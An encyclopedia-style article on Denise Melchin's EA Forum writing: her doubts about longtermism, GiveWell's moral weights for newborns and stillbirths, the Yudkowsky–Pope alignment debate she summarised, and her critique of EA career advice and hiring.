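# Denise Melchin's EA Forum writing on community priorities and cause prioritization

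## What has Denise Melchin written, and what are her doubts about longtermism?

Denise Melchin has long written for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. Her best-known post explains why she is probably not a longtermist. Her other writing there covers how to choose between causes, where committed people should put their careers and money, and how the site's community reasons and treats its critics.

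Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Its members form partly a professional network and partly a social community, according to the EA Forum's *Community* page. Some give a tenth or more of their income to charities that prevent malaria. Others work against factory farming, or on the risks from engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. The EA Forum is the movement's main public discussion site. It launched in 2014, relaunched in a rebuilt version in 2018, and is supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the site's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry. Users write posts and comments and vote on each other's contributions, and the votes count toward each author's score, called karma. Short, informal notes are called quick takes (formerly shortform posts).

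Much of the argument on the EA Forum concerns cause prioritization, or comparing problems such as malaria, factory farming and AI risk to decide which should get money and work first. The deepest disagreement is over longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Longtermists hold this view because most people who will ever live may live in the future. Boaz (2022) quotes this usual wording in *Why I am not a longtermist* and adds that "long term" can mean many thousands of years or more. Philosophers also use stronger versions. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) takes it as the thesis that in a large class of decisions the best thing we can do is whatever is best for the long-term future, and asks how large that class is.

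Longtermists have mostly worked on existential risk, which the EA Forum's *Existential risk* page defines as a risk that threatens to destroy the long-term potential of life. Human extinction is the clearest example, but the definition also includes an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent failure to reach some good state that was attainable.

Neartermism, by contrast, is the practice of prioritizing help for people and animals alive now or soon. Some in the movement dislike the word because it can suggest caring less about people simply because they are born later. Melchin, whose display name on the Forum is now D_M_x, called the term "completely fine" in a comment and guessed that it sounds negative only because longtermism predominates in the community.

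### Posts, quick takes and comments

Melchin has been involved in the EA community since 2012 and was for a time funding manager of the EA Meta Fund, which made grants to projects that support the movement. Most of her Forum writing is comments. A copy of her profile stored in June 2026, under the name D_M_x, showed 305 comments and 4,246 karma. She said in 2020 that she "very rarely" writes full posts, and four of them contain most of her argument.

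The earliest of these posts is Melchin's *Against prediction markets*, from 12 May 2018. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the prices are read as probabilities. Many people in EA had championed these markets as a way to improve institutions' forecasts. Melchin argued that the movement overrated them, both for high-stakes forecasting and for casual use.

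Melchin published *Doing good is as good as it ever was*, a post about morale that won an EA Forum Prize, on 22 January 2020. Effective altruism had first attracted people with the news that donating a tenth of an ordinary income could save a life or more every year. Longtermism then raised the stakes to billions of future lives, and people who had got used to that scale felt that anything smaller was a failure. Melchin replied that saving a life had not become any less important.

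*My mistakes on the path to impact*, from late 2020, is the most personal of the four. Melchin listed the decisions that she estimated had lowered her expected impact, and analysed their causes so that others could avoid the same mistakes. She published the post on longtermism on 23 September 2021.

Her shorter pieces include a quick take on the community's focus on longtermism and a note on how little weight the charity evaluator GiveWell gives to the death of a baby compared with that of an adult. In comments, she often presses other writers for a number or a concrete step. Commenting as D_M_x on a post about the harm that fish-eaters do to animals, she asked for data on how much fish people eat once they give up meat. When another author called for an enormous effort on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, she objected that this "still isn't an action plan"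 and asked what a convinced reader should do next. She also wrote a fifteen-point summary of one critic's case against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, to check that she had understood both men, and ended it with what still puzzled her.

### The 2021 post

In *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, Melchin (2021) arranges her doubts by crux, meaning a point that would change her conclusion if she were wrong about it. After each, she says what evidence would move her. The "probably" in the title reflects real uncertainty, since she had not looked into most of the cruxes thoroughly. When somebody later asked for strong critiques of longtermism, Melchin, posting as D_M_x, answered that she had never meant the piece as one, "only to briefly explore my personal disagreements". The EA Handbook, a set of introductory readings, nevertheless included it as its critical piece, which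 left her partly pleased but more dismayed.

Melchin's doubts about longtermism begin with her values, because she is much more interested in making the future good than in making it long or big. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them, so they count creating a happy life as a gain, just as they count improving an existing one. For them, the worst thing about extinction is the enormous number of good lives that would never happen. Melchin gives some value to creating happy people, but much less than to making sure that people are not in misery. So she is not very troubled that humanity might never spread to the stars, or by the potential lost in an extinction, but she cares a great deal about what an extinction would do to the people living through it.

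Melchin wrote that she "absolutely" values positive experiences, but puts them a bit lower, relative to avoiding misery, than the longtermists around her do. She was correcting commenters who came close to reading her as saying that only suffering counts. She also considers other things bad, including meaninglessness. She did not want her own values to settle the matter. If most people in the world turned out to care about a larger future population, she would give that goal much more priority, though she would listen to many different groups rather than add up individual votes, and would give extra weight to those who suffer most.

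Two pessimistic judgments support Melchin's preference for a good future over a long one. The first is about people: she observes that humanity lets millions die of hunger and keeps billions of animals in factory farms, and that most people who know they could do more about it do not. She cares whether people are good as well as whether they live well, and she does not accept laziness as an excuse. The second is about progress. She agrees that poverty, early death and slavery have declined, but suspects that the view that the world is steadily improving depends on uncommon values, because the gains are mostly in preventing harm. People who care more about loyalty or sanctity may see no improvement, and someone who gives great weight to farmed animals may see a decline.

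The best objection to this part of *Why I am probably not a longtermist* came from commenters who shared its pessimism but drew the opposite conclusion. Longtermism requires only that the future matters a great deal and that we can affect it. If the future may well be terrible, making it less terrible could be the most important work there is. Some people who care mainly about suffering are longtermists for this reason, and they work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Melchin said she would try to respond to that point elsewhere. The objection seems right about this part of her argument, because her judgments about people and progress are reasons not to spend everything on human survival, but they don't count against other long-term work. Her case against longtermism as a whole therefore depends on the two doubts that follow, which are more about facts than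 values.

**How long the future will be.** A vast future requires what longtermists call existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction falls to a very low level and stays there. If the risk were a constant 10% per century, humanity could expect to last about ten more centuries. To expect a million years, it would need a constant risk of about 0.01% per century. Melchin does not see how the world would get from 10% to 0.01%. People who worked on existential risk had spent years convincing her that the dangers were large, and she wrote that then being told the future was probably immense gave her "a sense of whiplash".

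Melchin had also suggested in the post that only "soft totalitarianism" could make civilization last so long, and several readers objected. She conceded that this claim was not central and restated her argument. She said that extinction risks have been rising in recent decades, and that unless humanity eliminates them, the future population will be far smaller and deserve less weight. A high risk of extinction is therefore "an argument against longtermism, not in favour of it". She suspected that people who expect existential security start out more optimistic about humanity than she does.

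One commenter had argued to Melchin that the dangers from AI and biotechnology are temporary dangers of a transition. Solving them would take coordination so difficult that a civilization that managed it once would have solved the problem for good. In the commenter's view, settling other planets would then protect humanity from any disaster confined to Earth. The commenter put the chance of an extremely long future, if humanity survives the present dangerous period, at well over 10%. This argument does explain how humanity could become secure, but it assumes that such solutions are permanent, which someone with Melchin's view of human conduct has little reason to accept.

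Melchin also distrusts rough expected-value estimates. An expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability, and the case for longtermism often depends on multiplying a gigantic number of future lives by a small and very uncertain chance of affecting them. Melchin prefers to weigh many separate considerations rather than let a single calculation decide. She does not reject such calculations in principle, but she has a "very poor" record with decisions based on them, because the value that her back-of-the-envelope sums predicted did not materialise. She also worries about Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff ends up dictating every choice. A commenter objected that this worry does not apply, because it is hardly far-fetched for humanity to last as long as an average mammal species. The objection has some force against the mugging comparison,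 but much less against her point about track records, since an estimate can be badly wrong even when the probability in it is not tiny.

Melchin doubts that people can reliably do good whose effects last beyond about 100 years, give or take a factor of three. She asked for examples of intended effects that had lasted more than a few hundred years, and readers suggested Jewish and Christian institutions built to preserve a faith, Chinese dynasties, and the constitution of the United States. The reader who gave most of these examples conceded that only a minority of such plans had worked. Another, who shared Melchin's scepticism, pointed out that the apostle Paul could not have guessed what his letters would lead to even two centuries later. The examples show that deliberate long-run influence is possible, but they can't settle Melchin's doubt about whether it is reliable, because they include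 only plans that succeeded.

She makes one exception, for lock-in, by which she means any state of the world that humanity could never escape, such as extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. If a lock-in is coming within the next century or so and people can prevent or shape it, what they do now could matter forever. Even then, she cares only about lock-ins that would leave the world worse than it is today, about as bad, or at most slightly better, which leaves longtermism a narrow scope in Thorstad's terms. A future in which everybody watches Netflix all day would disappoint her, but she would not work to prevent it, since nobody in it starves. She avoids the term "existential risk" in this part of the post because the standard definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also counts a failure to reach a technologically transformed, "transhumanist" future as a catastrophe, and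 she considers such a failure irrelevant.

The strongest reply in the comments addressed the exception for bad lock-ins. The commenter wrote that longtermists already work mainly on extinction, permanent collapse and the use of AI to lock in bad values, and asked how this could be a criticism of them. In *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, Melchin had already partly conceded the point. She wrote that if bad lock-ins proved likely enough to deserve the focus, she could imagine calling her worldview longtermist "when pushed", though she would still feel culturally apart from other longtermists. The dispute then depends on how probable such lock-ins are and whether anyone can do much about them, which she said she did not yet know enough about.

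### A worldview and not a ranking of causes

Melchin writes near the top of the post that it is about "the worldview called longtermism" and "does not describe a position on cause prioritisation", two things that readers often confuse. Causes that people associate with longtermism may matter for reasons unrelated to the distant future. For example, a longtermist may fund work to prevent an engineered pandemic for the sake of all the generations that would otherwise never exist, while a person who cares only about the next thirty years may fund it because a pandemic could kill a great many people alive now.

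The post's one piece of practical advice is conditional. If there is no way to avoid or shape a bad lock-in within the next few decades, Melchin expects "traditional neartermist" work to be best, a view she describes as very close to that of Alexander Berger, then a co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She left open whether the condition holds and planned to investigate it. She therefore does not advise anyone to give up work on AI or pandemics, and her worldview alone does not determine where she would donate next.

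A comment Melchin later added under the post, as D_M_x, is consistent with this. It lists later writing relevant to her doubts, starting with arguments for reducing existential risk on empirical rather than philosophical grounds, an approach she "could not be more supportive of". One of these is an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for reducing existential risk.

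## How did she think near-term and long-term causes should be weighed?

Melchin's worldview does not determine which causes should get money first. She gives her views on that choice in scattered comments, where she often takes another person's values as given and asks which option would serve them best.

In *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, she argued for listening to many groups instead of adding up individual votes. She reasoned that this gives rarer worldviews more weight and does not reward a group for outbreeding the others or spreading its values "in an imperialist fashion".

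Her comments on abortion are one example. When another user proposed reducing abortions for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist, Melchin, posting as D_M_x, replied that anyone with that goal should look for ways to help women have more children, and that preventing abortions was not obviously the best way. The user agreed that helping families have the children they want would probably do more. Melchin also wrote that moral concerns about abortion itself led her towards family planning charities, because she understood that better access to contraception was one of the best ways to reduce abortions. Calum Miller replied that the evidence was "surprisingly slim" and that few women in developing countries go without contraception for lack of access. That dispute is factual, so people can pursue it without first agreeing on the moral status of an embryo.

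Longtermists can reply that some causes matter far more than others under almost any set of values, so it makes little difference whose values come first. One commenter on the 2021 post wrote that many moral theories imply longtermism, citing a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Another listed things besides happiness that an empty future would lack, including friendship, art, discovery and the continuation of traditions.

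Other readers doubted that these values give a reason to create more people. A person can want freedom for everyone who exists without thinking it good to create more people so that they can be free. The commenters also discussed survey research on whether people find extinction uniquely bad, meaning that going from 80% of people dead to everyone dead is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead. About half of the British sample and under 40% of the American sample said extinction was uniquely bad when asked to consider the very long-term consequences. More agreed when they had to assume a future without war, crime or depression. The commenter who had appealed to many values then made a weaker claim, that extinction would be very bad on a significant fraction of non-utilitarian views, especially if the future looks fairly good.

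The weaker claim seems right, since extinction is bad on nearly every outlook for the deaths alone. But that doesn't make it everyone's top priority. On most outlooks, extinction ranks far above malaria or factory farming only if one also accepts the assumptions about a long and good future that Melchin doubts.

Because Melchin doubted that people can reliably influence the distant future, she did not find "improving institutional decision-making" compelling unless it could prevent or shape a lock-in. One commenter objected that ignorance about the far future is no reason to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The commenter argued that if an asteroid were approaching and nobody was sure how to deflect it, people should spend a great deal of money on finding out. The analogy supports research, but it assumes that the threat is already known, and Melchin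 was unsure whether there was a bad lock-in ahead that anyone could influence.

She described longtermism as predominant in the EA community. *EA is more than longtermism*, a short Forum post, concluded that EA had not become solely longtermist. Both can be true, because a mostly longtermist movement can still fund other causes.

### Spreadsheets and feelings

Melchin is attached to spreadsheets despite her poor record with rough expected-value calculations. She asked Saulius, a Forum writer who had compared several causes, which one Saulius would put first. Saulius answered that it was probably existential risk, and on some days farmed animals. Saulius reasoned that farmed-animal charities seem to help several animals significantly for each dollar, while charities for people spend hundreds or even thousands of dollars to help one person as much. Saulius considered a human more important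 than another animal, but not thousands of times more.

Saulius's answer also described feelings that no calculation captures, and D_M_x called it beautiful. She said her own emotions sometimes affected how she saw different causes. She thought it was good to feel this occasionally, but it made her "more strict about relying on spreadsheets". Saulius disagreed, saying that choosing a cause means deciding what to do with one's life, and that a spreadsheet can inform the emotions that make this decision but cannot replace them.

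In another comment, Melchin worried that her feelings could distort her priorities. When she was in a good mood, it took effort to remember how badly off many people and animals are, and she did not want to give the worst off lower priority as a result. A written comparison does not change with her mood. Using one is compatible with her distrust of expected-value calculations, because a table of measured costs and deaths is much more reliable than a guess multiplied by trillions of future lives.

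But she was wary of pursuing any single measure too far. In the 2021 post, she wrote that good trends can overshoot when people optimise too narrowly, and called optimising for profit the clearest example. She thought hedonism and individualism had both done good but were at or near the point of making the world worse.

### How much an infant's death counts

D_M_x was "pretty taken aback" to find that GiveWell's published moral weights valued saving a baby only about as much as saving a person in their late thirties, who has already lived almost half a life. She added that GiveWell's graph made the drop in value at the youngest ages look gentler than it was, because the horizontal axis was not to scale.

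For comparison, she used the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a standard health measure equal to one lost year of healthy life. A simple count of lost years ranks a newborn's death as the worst, because a newborn loses the most years. GiveWell (2020) uses a different unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. In that unit, it valued preventing the death of a child under five from malaria at 116.9, preventing a malaria death at five or over at 83.1, and preventing a newborn's death from syphilis at 84. It valued averting a stillbirth one month before birth at 33.4, and a year of healthy life at 2.3.

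GiveWell gave two reasons for not weighing deaths by years of life lost. Many people, including its own staff and donors, say they would rather prevent an older child's death than a newborn's. Counting years lost also puts no weight on a stillbirth late in pregnancy but a great deal on a death just after birth, and GiveWell found a gradual increase more plausible.

The evidence for the exact numbers is thin. GiveWell surveyed about 70 of its largest donors and gave their answers 60% of the weight, with 30% for years of life lost and 10% for one staff member's earlier judgments. The figure for stillbirths came from the donors alone. GiveWell had also funded a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. That survey had no questions about newborns, so GiveWell had no answers from people like those its programmes serve on the question that troubled Melchin.

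GiveWell's later figures still show the pattern she objected to. As of July 2025, GiveWell (2025) assigned a value of 84 to averting a newborn's death, 86 to averting a forty-year-old's, and a peak of 134 to averting the death of a child aged five to nine. The survey respondents in Ghana and Kenya had valued young children much more than adults, whereas GiveWell's staff had earlier valued adults more. GiveWell says it remains "unsatisfied" with its approach, which it describes as a series of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale.

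Melchin discussed deaths before birth in *Cause exploration prizes: preventing stillbirths* (2022), an unfinished essay she entered in an Open Philanthropy contest. Two million babies a year are stillborn, which she defined as dying after 28 weeks of pregnancy but before birth, and almost half of them are alive when labour starts. She argued that it is hard to defend giving full weight to a baby who dies minutes after birth and none to one who dies minutes before. Since 2000, child mortality had fallen by about half but stillbirths by only a third, which suggested to her that a funder focused on stillbirths could achieve more.

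Syphilis looked especially promising. Melchin cited figures that 2.9% of pregnant women in sub-Saharan Africa have it, and that without treatment up to 40% of their babies may be stillborn or die as newborns. A test costs less than a dollar and gives a result in 15 minutes. After writing the essay, she learned that GiveWell had already recommended a grant for this work. The grant, recommended in August 2020, was $3.9 million for the charity Evidence Action to help Liberia's government test and treat pregnant women (GiveWell, 2021). Clinics there already tested most pregnant women for HIV but fewer than 10% for syphilis, and a combined test could detect both.

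In a follow-up comment, Melchin reported that GiveWell's analysis gave "33 QALYs" to each stillbirth averted. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year lived in full health, but GiveWell's number is in doublings of consumption. GiveWell counts a healthy year as 2.3 of these units, so its figure of 33.4 equals about 14.5 healthy years, less than half the number Melchin reported. She also noted that the number matched one she had once found for Britain's National Health Service, but if that figure was in QALYs, the two do not agree.

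More importantly, she observed that GiveWell counted stillbirths as lives in its estimate for the syphilis programme, which was a little over $1,000 per life saved, but not in its estimate for malaria nets. This can make a large difference. For example, a programme that spent $100,000 and averted 40 newborn deaths and 60 stillbirths would cost $1,000 per life saved if both counted, but $2,500 if only the newborns did.

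For malaria, GiveWell instead added 9% to the value of nets to cover stillbirths, which Melchin thought should be about twice as high. She estimated that malaria causes one stillbirth for every two deaths of children under five. If a stillbirth is worth 33/84 of a child's death, the addition should be half of that, or about 20%. But 84 is GiveWell's weight for a newborn who dies of syphilis. Using 116.9, the correct weight for a young child who dies of malaria, lowers the addition to about 14%. It would be lower still if GiveWell applied its percentage to a total that included other benefits of nets, such as deaths averted among adults. GiveWell's 9% therefore looks too low, but by less than she calculated.

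An invented example shows how the weight can reverse a ranking. *Cause exploration prizes: preventing stillbirths* points out that nets given to a whole community also protect babies before birth, while early childhood vaccines do not. Suppose that for the same money a vaccine programme saves 110 children under five, while a net programme saves 100 and also averts 50 stillbirths. Each child's life counts for 116.9 units.

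| Value of averting one stillbirth | Net programme | Vaccine programme | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignored) | 11,690 | 12,859 | Vaccines |
| 33.4 (GiveWell's 2020 weight) | 13,360 | 12,859 | Nets |
| 84 (the same as a newborn's death) | 15,890 | 12,859 | Nets |

The two programmes tie when a stillbirth counts for about 23 units. A donor who is confident the true value is well above or below that can choose between them without settling on an exact number.

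GiveWell has kept funding syphilis treatment despite its uncertainty about these weights. In July 2022, it recommended about $15 million for similar work in Zambia and Cameroon. It added funding for Zambia in July 2025, partly to pay for training that a foreign aid freeze had left unfunded, according to GiveWell's *Evidence Action — Syphilis Screening and Treatment in Pregnancy in Zambia* (2026).

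### AI and existential risk

Melchin looked for the same kind of evidence on existential risk. She asked whether a research project on engineered pandemics and similar threats would publish its results, because she wanted "a better sense of biosecurity risk in numbers". She also welcomed empirical arguments, including one by the blogger Scott Alexander. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander (2022) advised people to leave out the philosophy when they talk to non-philosophers. He cited a forecast that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. On such a timescale, AI that does not share human goals could kill people who are alive now, so people can care about the risk without a theory about the distant future.

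Alexander also tried to find a case in which longtermists and careful short-termists would choose differently. One option is certain to rescue a billion people from poverty. The other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and a short-termist has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist also counts the future generations who would never be born if the war happened, and so chooses the second option. Alexander considered the case artificial because nobody can offer to rescue a billion people with certainty.

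Alexander then valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of humanity at about 7,000 present lives, which would cost around $30 million to save through charities of the kind GiveWell recommends. He thought that $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. If so, reducing existential risk can compete with preventing malaria even for a donor who ignores the far future.

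This step needs more support than he gave it. In *antimonyanthony's shortform*, antimonyanthony responded to arguments of this type by saying that a high risk of extinction is not enough. Advocates must also show that people can reduce the risk cheaply enough to do more good than global health or animal welfare work, and antimonyanthony found such arguments lacking.

MacAskill, replying to Alexander, worried about people who had accepted the conclusion without the philosophy. Someone who cares only about the present generation might decide that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh a small risk of disaster, and try to speed up its development. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined because of the immediate danger might leave. By November 2023, Barnes (2023) saw EA organisations moving from longtermism to the language of global catastrophic risks, as he wrote in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*.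 He was mildly against the change because it might bring in money but harm other long-term work and the community's reasoning.

MacAskill's first worry is reasonable, because if later generations don't matter, it can make sense to risk extinction for a large gain within one's own lifetime. The worry applies less to Melchin, who cares very much about leaving the world in a good state for later generations. The objection about cost is harder for her to answer, and she raised a version of it herself in 2023.

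Melchin asked for an action plan from an author posting as leopold, who wanted work on AI alignment on the scale of the moon landing. She asked him to suppose he had already convinced her, most of the EA Forum and half of the university-educated professionals in his city. One reader suggested a line of research for alignment researchers, and said people in finance might use their influence to encourage more of it. Another mentioned the ideas listed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and said the post was mainly meant to motivate people. The replies included suggestions for specialists, but much less for the large group of people she had imagined him convincing.

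She also tried to work out how dangerous AI was likely to be, although she described herself as a "non-ML [machine learning] person". Her fifteen-point summary compares Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism with the replies of Quintin Pope, who thinks alignment will be easier. Several points concern whether future AI will resemble the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky doubted that the methods behind those systems would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, and expected possible AI designs to vary enormously. Pope thought the methods could scale up, and that systems trained on human writing would end up fairly close to human minds.

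The two men also drew different lessons from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky concluded from this that training an AI towards a goal does not make it want that goal. Pope answered, in Melchin's summary, that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it. He argued that an AI's training data, by contrast, directly includes human values, and that its developers can correct it when it acts against them.

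They disagreed about computer security for similar reasons. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to adopt the field's habit of looking for every way a system could fail. Pope replied that most fields, and parents raising children, manage without it, and that a model in training does not face adversaries as a computer network does. He also pointed out that neural networks had worked better than Yudkowsky expected, and suspected that Yudkowsky was misjudging the difficulty of alignment too.

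Melchin ended by asking why Yudkowsky treats progress in present AI systems as evidence that the danger is getting closer, if he fears a kind of AI very unlike them. Her first point partly answers this, because Yudkowsky thought that heavy investment in AI might fund the discovery of a different method.

Events since then have favoured Pope on scaling. The leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks trained on data, and they are far more capable than those of 2023. His optimism about alignment has less support, because methods for aligning and monitoring the strongest models are still imperfect. Melchin's puzzle has also become less pressing. If present methods keep producing more capable systems, those systems provide evidence about the danger, and a pessimist no longer has to predict a different kind of AI. The pessimist still has to show that the arguments from evolution and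 computer security apply to these systems, which Pope denied.

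## Where did she think committed people should put their careers and money?

Melchin had asked leopold what a city's convinced professionals should do. In her own writing on careers, she gives most committed people fairly ordinary advice, which is to become good at something, look for work well beyond the organisations that call themselves EA, and donate. She came to this view partly through a job search that went badly.

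### The mistakes she listed

Melchin discovered EA a few months before she started university, when she wanted to become a researcher. While studying mathematics in Germany, she volunteered a great deal for the movement, mostly on community building and decisions about large grants. She finished her degree in early 2017 and did an unpaid internship at an EA organisation that summer. In 2018 she applied for about seven research and grantmaking jobs, all at EA organisations, and reached the last stage four times. Open Philanthropy offered her a three-month trial, the closest she came to a job, but then could not provide a visa. The next year she worked part-time for a researcher on a grant. She became a data analyst in the British Civil Service in January 2020 and had been promoted by November.

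In *My mistakes on the path to impact*, Melchin names three bad decisions:

- She neglected career capital, meaning the skills, credentials and contacts that help a person later. She stopped trying to do well in her degree and learned little programming.
- She applied for only about seven jobs in the year after her internship, "way too small a number for anyone who actually wants a job!"
- She gave up on EA organisations after a year and a half and began applying for ordinary jobs, but then accepted the part-time research post, which had little to recommend it except its connection to EA.

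She thought the research post had done much less damage than the other two decisions. Almost three years passed between her graduation and what she called a "real job".

Much of her explanation concerns deference, which means adopting the conclusions of people who seem to know better. Between about 2015 and 2019, the main message she took from the community was that she should defer rather than trust her own judgement, "but without explicit instructions how and who to defer to". She had already given up political work because she believed people in EA did not consider it valuable. She later regretted this, since some of her former colleagues had risen far in politics. When the leader of an organisation told her she could work there, she took it literally. She also expected her years of volunteering to earn her a secure role.

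In 2015, people in the movement began to say that EA was "talent-constrained", meaning it lacked suitable people more than money. Until then, Melchin had been prepared to go into academia or advocacy, or to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Now she assumed she would work at an EA organisation. She did not blame 80,000 Hours for this. Its written advice was to keep one's options open and have a Plan A, B and Z, but she had paid more attention to the simplified version people repeated to each other.

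In a later comment, Melchin wrote that she was no longer sure she had deferred too much. She thought her mistake was deferring on a vague question, "what should I be doing?", to a vague sense of what the community wanted. She should have split the question into parts, such as which causes matter most, which roles within them are promising and which of those would suit her, and then decided for each part whether anyone else knew better. 80,000 Hours might well know which roles in a field were promising, but no experts were studying which jobs she might excel at.

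The post also gives several causes that have less to do with the community's opinions. Melchin had followed risk-taking advice meant for graduates with better credentials than hers, without considering that failure would leave her unemployed with no particular skills. She had looked for meaning in a few rejections when she needed to send many more applications. Most employers wanted a person who was excited about the role and could solve their specific problems, but she had assumed that they wanted someone generally clever and that having no strong preferences would make her look cooperative. The long search also damaged her motivation, and because she had "left no line of retreat", she found it hard to admit that the plan might fail.

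She valued having a job most for showing her how good other people were. She had thought that "figuring out what you are good at" meant discovering her own level at each skill, but at work she learned that it mostly means comparing yourself with others. She turned out to be better than other analysts at some things she had considered weaknesses.

### How readers replied

The commenter MichaelA warned readers not to conclude too much from seven applications. MichaelA had applied for about 30 roles in 2019, about 25 of them at EA organisations, and received two offers. If every application had the same independent 2-in-30 chance of success, the chance of getting no offers would be about 62% after seven applications and about 13% after 30. Real chances differ between people and improve with experience. A year later, MichaelA received four offers from about 11 applications.

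Melchin agreed, but doubted that "EA jobs" was a useful category, because the roles have so little in common. She thought people should first ask which field they want to work in and what kind of role would suit them. Most of those roles will be outside EA organisations.

MichaelA also pointed out that an EA organisation is the best place for some people, and that it is hard to know in advance for whom. MichaelA's advice to those who are unsure was therefore to apply both inside and outside the movement. Melchin objected that reaching the last stage at EA organisations routinely took her a dozen hours and often dozens, which had never happened with other employers. MichaelA had noticed no clear difference, and had applied while working full-time.

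Commenters also debated whether distorted advice had done any harm. One thought that even a crude version of 80,000 Hours' message was better than what graduates usually get, which is guidance only from companies trying to recruit them. Another replied that people who act on such advice are already unusually altruistic, and might have gone into policy, research or charity work without it. The second comparison fits Melchin's case better, because she gave up political work and neglected a degree that could have led to research.

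Her story is only one case, and with a visa the same plan might have looked like a success. But her criticism of the plan does not depend on how it turned out, since a person with one narrow goal and few other skills is taking a large risk even if the plan succeeds.

A reader suggested that an EA programme could pay Melchin for her past volunteering, so that the movement would "get to keep" her. She replied that she was still there, reading the comment, and that money was not her only reason for leaving. She much preferred a "real job" to a grant, because working at an organisation provides plenty of feedback, as well as experience that later employers can recognise. She also invited anyone who wanted to pay her six figures to write blog posts to let her know.

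### Too many people for a few organisations

Melchin had objected to the community's focus on a few employers before she wrote about her own search. On 26 February 2019, a pseudonymous writer published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The writer had applied for 20 positions in a year, nearly all in longtermist research, grantmaking or movement building, and received no offers. The applications had taken seven or eight weeks of full-time work. The post became one of the most popular on the Forum.

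Florent Berthet replied with a list of remedies, including founding more organisations and expanding existing ones so they could hire more people. Melchin called this "continuing to pursue a failing strategy". She argued that the community was growing faster than the organisations, so there were unlikely to be enough jobs in the medium term. She wanted EA to stop "channelling all committed people to a few organisations" and to build stronger networks within professions. She found it "catastrophic" that people now saw applying for the same few jobs as their main EA activity, when they could have been increasing their donations or investing in promising careers elsewhere.

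Suppose, for example, that there are 2,000 committed people and 200 jobs, and that the number of people grows by 20% a year.

| | Committed people | Jobs | People without one of these jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| After five years, if jobs grow by 10% a year | 4,977 | 322 | 4,655 |
| After five years, if jobs grow by 20% a year | 4,977 | 498 | 4,479 |

Even if the organisations grew twice as fast, nine in ten people would still need another plan. Melchin added that the community's growth might be slowing, perhaps because being in EA had come to mean applying unsuccessfully for the same jobs.

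Faster hiring would still be valuable, because in the example it creates 176 more jobs, and each could matter a great deal if the work is important. Open Philanthropy's recruiter wrote in the thread that there were many strong candidates and that his organisation was bad at using them. That is a reason to improve the organisations as well as to send people elsewhere. Berthet told Melchin that he wanted to do both, and that the community should describe the work of EA organisations as only "the tip of the iceberg".

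Expansion is also slower than it looks from outside. An 80,000 Hours employee explained that hiring and training take up the time of staff who would otherwise be doing the work. He said that the phrase "talent gaps" had caused a lot of confusion, for which his organisation was partly to blame, because the main shortage was of very specific skills, which a clever and committed graduate may not have.

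Melchin also claimed that EA organisations could "get away with" such demanding hiring rounds only because so many committed people would put up with them, and that most companies could not. Aaron Gertler disagreed, saying that his longest EA application took about as long as one to a hedge fund, and that only the EA organisation paid him for his time. Another commenter said that four to eight hours was normal for the teaching and software jobs she knew about. Melchin's claim seems true of some professions but not of the most competitive ones. Long applications are harder for people without savings, which is one reason Open Philanthropy paid applicants for its work tests.

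People were still arguing about the shortage of jobs in 2026. In a February discussion of *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026), Nick Laing saw a mismatch between telling people that the world needs them to work on AI and having too few jobs for even half of the good candidates. Another participant reasoned that if the problems were really urgent, organisations would be hiring aggressively and training strong people who were not yet perfect fits. If organisations hold back because they can't coordinate more staff, improving their ability to coordinate would itself be very valuable. This is a good argument for more jobs, but funders and managers would have to act on it, and an applicant who needs work this year cannot wait for them to do so.

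In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a hiring manager argued that individual organisations can offer job security and reward commitment, but "the movement" cannot, because it is only a mixture of people and groups acting independently. Melchin had expected that kind of reward for her volunteering.

### Trading places between causes

In 2018, Melchin had given a more theoretical reason for looking widely. In *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, D_M_x (2018) argued that people in EA should put personal fit first when choosing what to work on, even if this takes them into a cause that is not their top priority. Comparative advantage is the idea from economics that a group achieves more when each member does the work they are best at relative to the others. Donors in EA already used the idea, for example by swapping donations across countries so that each donor could claim a tax exemption.

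Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana cares most about preventing pandemics and Ben cares most about farmed animals. In a year, Ana could produce 6 units of useful pandemic work or 10 of animal work, while Ben could produce 10 units of pandemic work or 6 of animal work. If each works on their favourite cause, both causes get 6 units. If they swap, both causes get 10, so Ana and Ben each do better by their own values.

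The swap works only if both of them move. If Ana moves to animal work and Ben stays there, animals get 16 units and pandemics get none, which is worse by Ana's values than where she started. In a large community, Ana doesn't need a particular partner, but she still needs some reason to believe that enough people are moving the other way. Without that reason, she should change causes only if her better fit makes up for the lower importance she gives to the work.

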